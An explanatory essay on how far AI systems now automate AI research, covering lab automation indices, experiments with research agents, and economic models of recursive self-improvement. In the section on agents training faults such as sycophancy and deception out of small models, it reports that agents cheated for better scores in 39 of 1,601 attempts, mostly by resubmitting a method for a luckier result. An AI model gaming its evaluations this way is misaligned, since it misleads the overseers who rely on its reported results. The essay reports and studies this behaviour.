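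Choosing research questions and judging results depend on tacit skill, which people have but can't fully put into words. An experienced researcher may suspect that a result is too good to be true long before finding the mistake. Students mostly learn this skill by working with a supervisor who repeatedly corrects their mistakes, such as using too small a sample. A machine might also acquire tacit skill, as AlphaZero did in Go, but feedback comes much more slowly in research than in a board game.

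### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement) (Raj, 2026, *AI is now building AI*). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, while more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

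Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the company notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. It also concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A change in the rater's standards between February and August could explain such a large rise more easily than consistently slightly generous ratings, which would inflate both figures.

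Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it wouldn't mean that Claude has a quarter of the ideas, because an AI could count as leading a task when a person chose the question and judged the answer. For example, a person at the hospital might tell an AI system to find out whether certain signals reveal a change in the data, and then check its report. Mint's list of what AL5 would add starts with identifying the problem and determining what work it needs.

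OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's own measurements, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) An agent that runs for eight hours and finds nothing still adds a workday to the total. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

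The company's figures on success are more informative. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully over six months, more than half of those that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The omitted tasks probably include much of the open-ended work, where success is hardest to define.

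OpenAI also divided its agents' output among six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share. On its own, this is weak evidence that agents do little planning, because the company measured output in tokens, or fragments of words. Deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than programming one, so planning would have a small share even if agents did a lot of it. But OpenAI says explicitly that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

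One of OpenAI's observations suggests that AI agents can do more than repeat what they have read. Several teams at the company held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 because agents had become good at fixing them, and one team stopped holding the sessions. No public text describes the faults of OpenAI's private equipment, so the agents presumably had to work many of them out from internal files and by trial and error.

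Anthropic has tried to measure judgement as well. According to gentic.news, the company compared the next steps that people chose in research sessions with those its models would have taken. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, with a newer model. If the comparison was fair, that is a gain in something that looks like tacit skill. However, each comparison covered a single step in a project that somebody had already set up, and Anthropic still considered people better at choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end.

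### Two questions without an answer key

The best outside test of these abilities is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was how to detect changed data, as in the hospital example, and the other was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt.

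Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for processors and full web access. A subagent reviewed finished drafts without seeing anything else. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own equipment, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The experimenters patched one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

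The papers themselves were bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, one received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The original authors found the agents' opening ideas similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on good ideas after tiny experiments. In the project on changed data, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". In the personas project, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five.

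Criticism didn't help much. The reviewing subagent never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the examples were hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. They received the right objection but gave it about as much weight as dozens of trivial ones.

We might expect this if a system has learned from text what reviewers complain about but not which complaints are fatal. Bad memory may also explain some of the bad judgement. The agents forgot plain instructions as the days went by, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory. The researchers who ran the study disagreed about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into an early conclusion.

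The experiment used only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way, although this time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days instead of leaving most of it unused. More seriously, no human researcher tried the same questions under the same conditions, and the original authors had worked on them for months. The experiment shows that the agents fell well short of good research, but it doesn't show that a person could have produced good research in six days.

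If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could improve agents by training them to produce research it rates highly, much as AlphaZero trained on won and lost games. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both. Finding out whether the reviewer can tell the difference would require testing it on good papers too.

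### Ten faults that come with a score

The same model did far better when people had already decided what counted as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, so this is largely the company's own result.

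Five agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and submit it to a separate evaluator. The result then went to a forum where the other agents could read it and borrow the code.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model gives truthful answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five such tests, and a method that left even one unimproved scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

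All ten faults became less common, though none disappeared. The improvement also carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had never seen, so the agents had not simply tuned their methods to the scores.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not test their ideas before submitting them, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods get scores that differ only by chance, the highest will typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

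They also started 30 new runs with a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This may mean that the agents already have good research judgement, or that judgement matters less when an agent can try 150 ideas in two days and see a score for each. The second explanation fits better, because the agents rarely strayed far from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach, which built on a published technique.

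Book learning seems to have helped a lot. When the experimenters removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum reduced it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly luck. Still, they suggest that the agents benefited both from what people had written and from what other agents had just found. Henrich thinks human technology develops in roughly the same way.

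Agents can also cheat to get a better score. The experimenters caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier result, and none of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported. Mistakes in research without a score may be harder to catch than this cheating was. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-supervise questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

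In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the Opus model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The weaker model improved the stronger one's behavior but not its research ability, so the improvement does not directly help with the next round of AI research.

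### Whether self-improvement has begun

Amodei's claim is hard to assess because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean such different things. The economist Tom Cunningham collected the competing meanings in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). A later note by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, sorts the main ones. Some writers count any feedback from AI systems to AI development. Others require growth faster than exponential, or a process that runs without people.

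Self-improvement has certainly begun in the loosest sense of the term, but not in the strictest. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary quotes Anthropic as saying that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". But in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said "We are not there yet". The September index has nothing at AL5, which is consistent with that.

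The number of automated tasks doesn't show whether progress has sped up. Claude now writes so much code at Anthropic that checking it has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its measures of coding and experiments do. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments even without automation.

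Fast progress also does not prove that the loop sustains itself, because progress can be fast for other reasons, such as companies continuing to buy more computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes the loop the way epidemiologists analyze an infection. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case, though there may be very few patients at first. Similarly, each improvement in AI might lead to more than one further improvement of the same size before anyone can see an acceleration.

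### Fifteen per cent a point

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how strong the loop is. They start from the growth model in which better researchers speed up progress, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

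In this loop, more capable AI increases the amount of research that gets done, more research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1%. For example, if 1% more research eventually makes the algorithms 2% more efficient, that elasticity is 2. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. With a fixed number of researchers and computers, progress keeps accelerating if the strength is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

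They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many tests. They find that the loop reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain is about 9%, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

The difference between 9% and 15% is larger than it looks, because each gain leads to further gains. The table below uses the 15% figure as the threshold and assumes the links stay constant. The last column shows the total eventual gain from one extra point, including these further gains.

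| Research gain per point | Gain from ten points | Strength of the loop | Total from one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.4 times | 0.6 | about 2.5 points |
| 12% | 3.1 times | 0.8 | about 5 points |
| 15% | 4.0 times | 1.0 | no limit |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 1.3 | no limit |

In the first row, one point of improvement leads to another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.5. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still more than double the effect of each improvement.

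Neither percentage is well established. The 9% comes from reports of how much faster AI makes engineers. One report of this kind, described by gentic.news, is a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, in which the median answer was that the company's best model roughly quadrupled their output. Those are the employees' own estimates, and output is not the same as progress. If engineers write code four times as fast but most of it doesn't matter, 9% is too high. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

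The threshold is just as sensitive to the estimate of how much research improves algorithms, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both as continuous rates. Suppose that effort triples every year. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about threefold a year for the main stage of training, which gives a ratio of 1, to tenfold for the whole process, which gives 2.1. If a threshold of 15% were based on the lower ratio, using the higher one with everything else unchanged would reduce it to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough at 9%.

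In a July note for METR about an earlier version of the work, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and named the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data would help, but AI companies have not published some of the most basic figures, such as how much computing power their research agents use.

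Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the model's condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating. A system might therefore keep getting better at making AI training more efficient while remaining poor at running a hospital. Chalmers's argument similarly allows an explosion in programming ability alone.

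But narrow ability may sustain the loop only briefly. Once AI has greatly improved the parts of training it is good at, the remaining parts limit further gains, like the tenth of research that only people can do. The researchers call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a finished model run faster, and less where a proper test takes a lot of them, as with a new architecture.

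How far a spurt would go depends on how much of AI progress resembles the tasks Chen and colleagues gave their agents, which had a number to improve, and how much resembles the questions Kirgis and colleagues used. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't either. Agents with mediocre judgement could keep the loop going for some time if most improvements come from trying many small changes and keeping whatever scores best. But if the large gains come from noticing that everyone has been improving the wrong number, progress will have to wait for a person or machine that can notice this.
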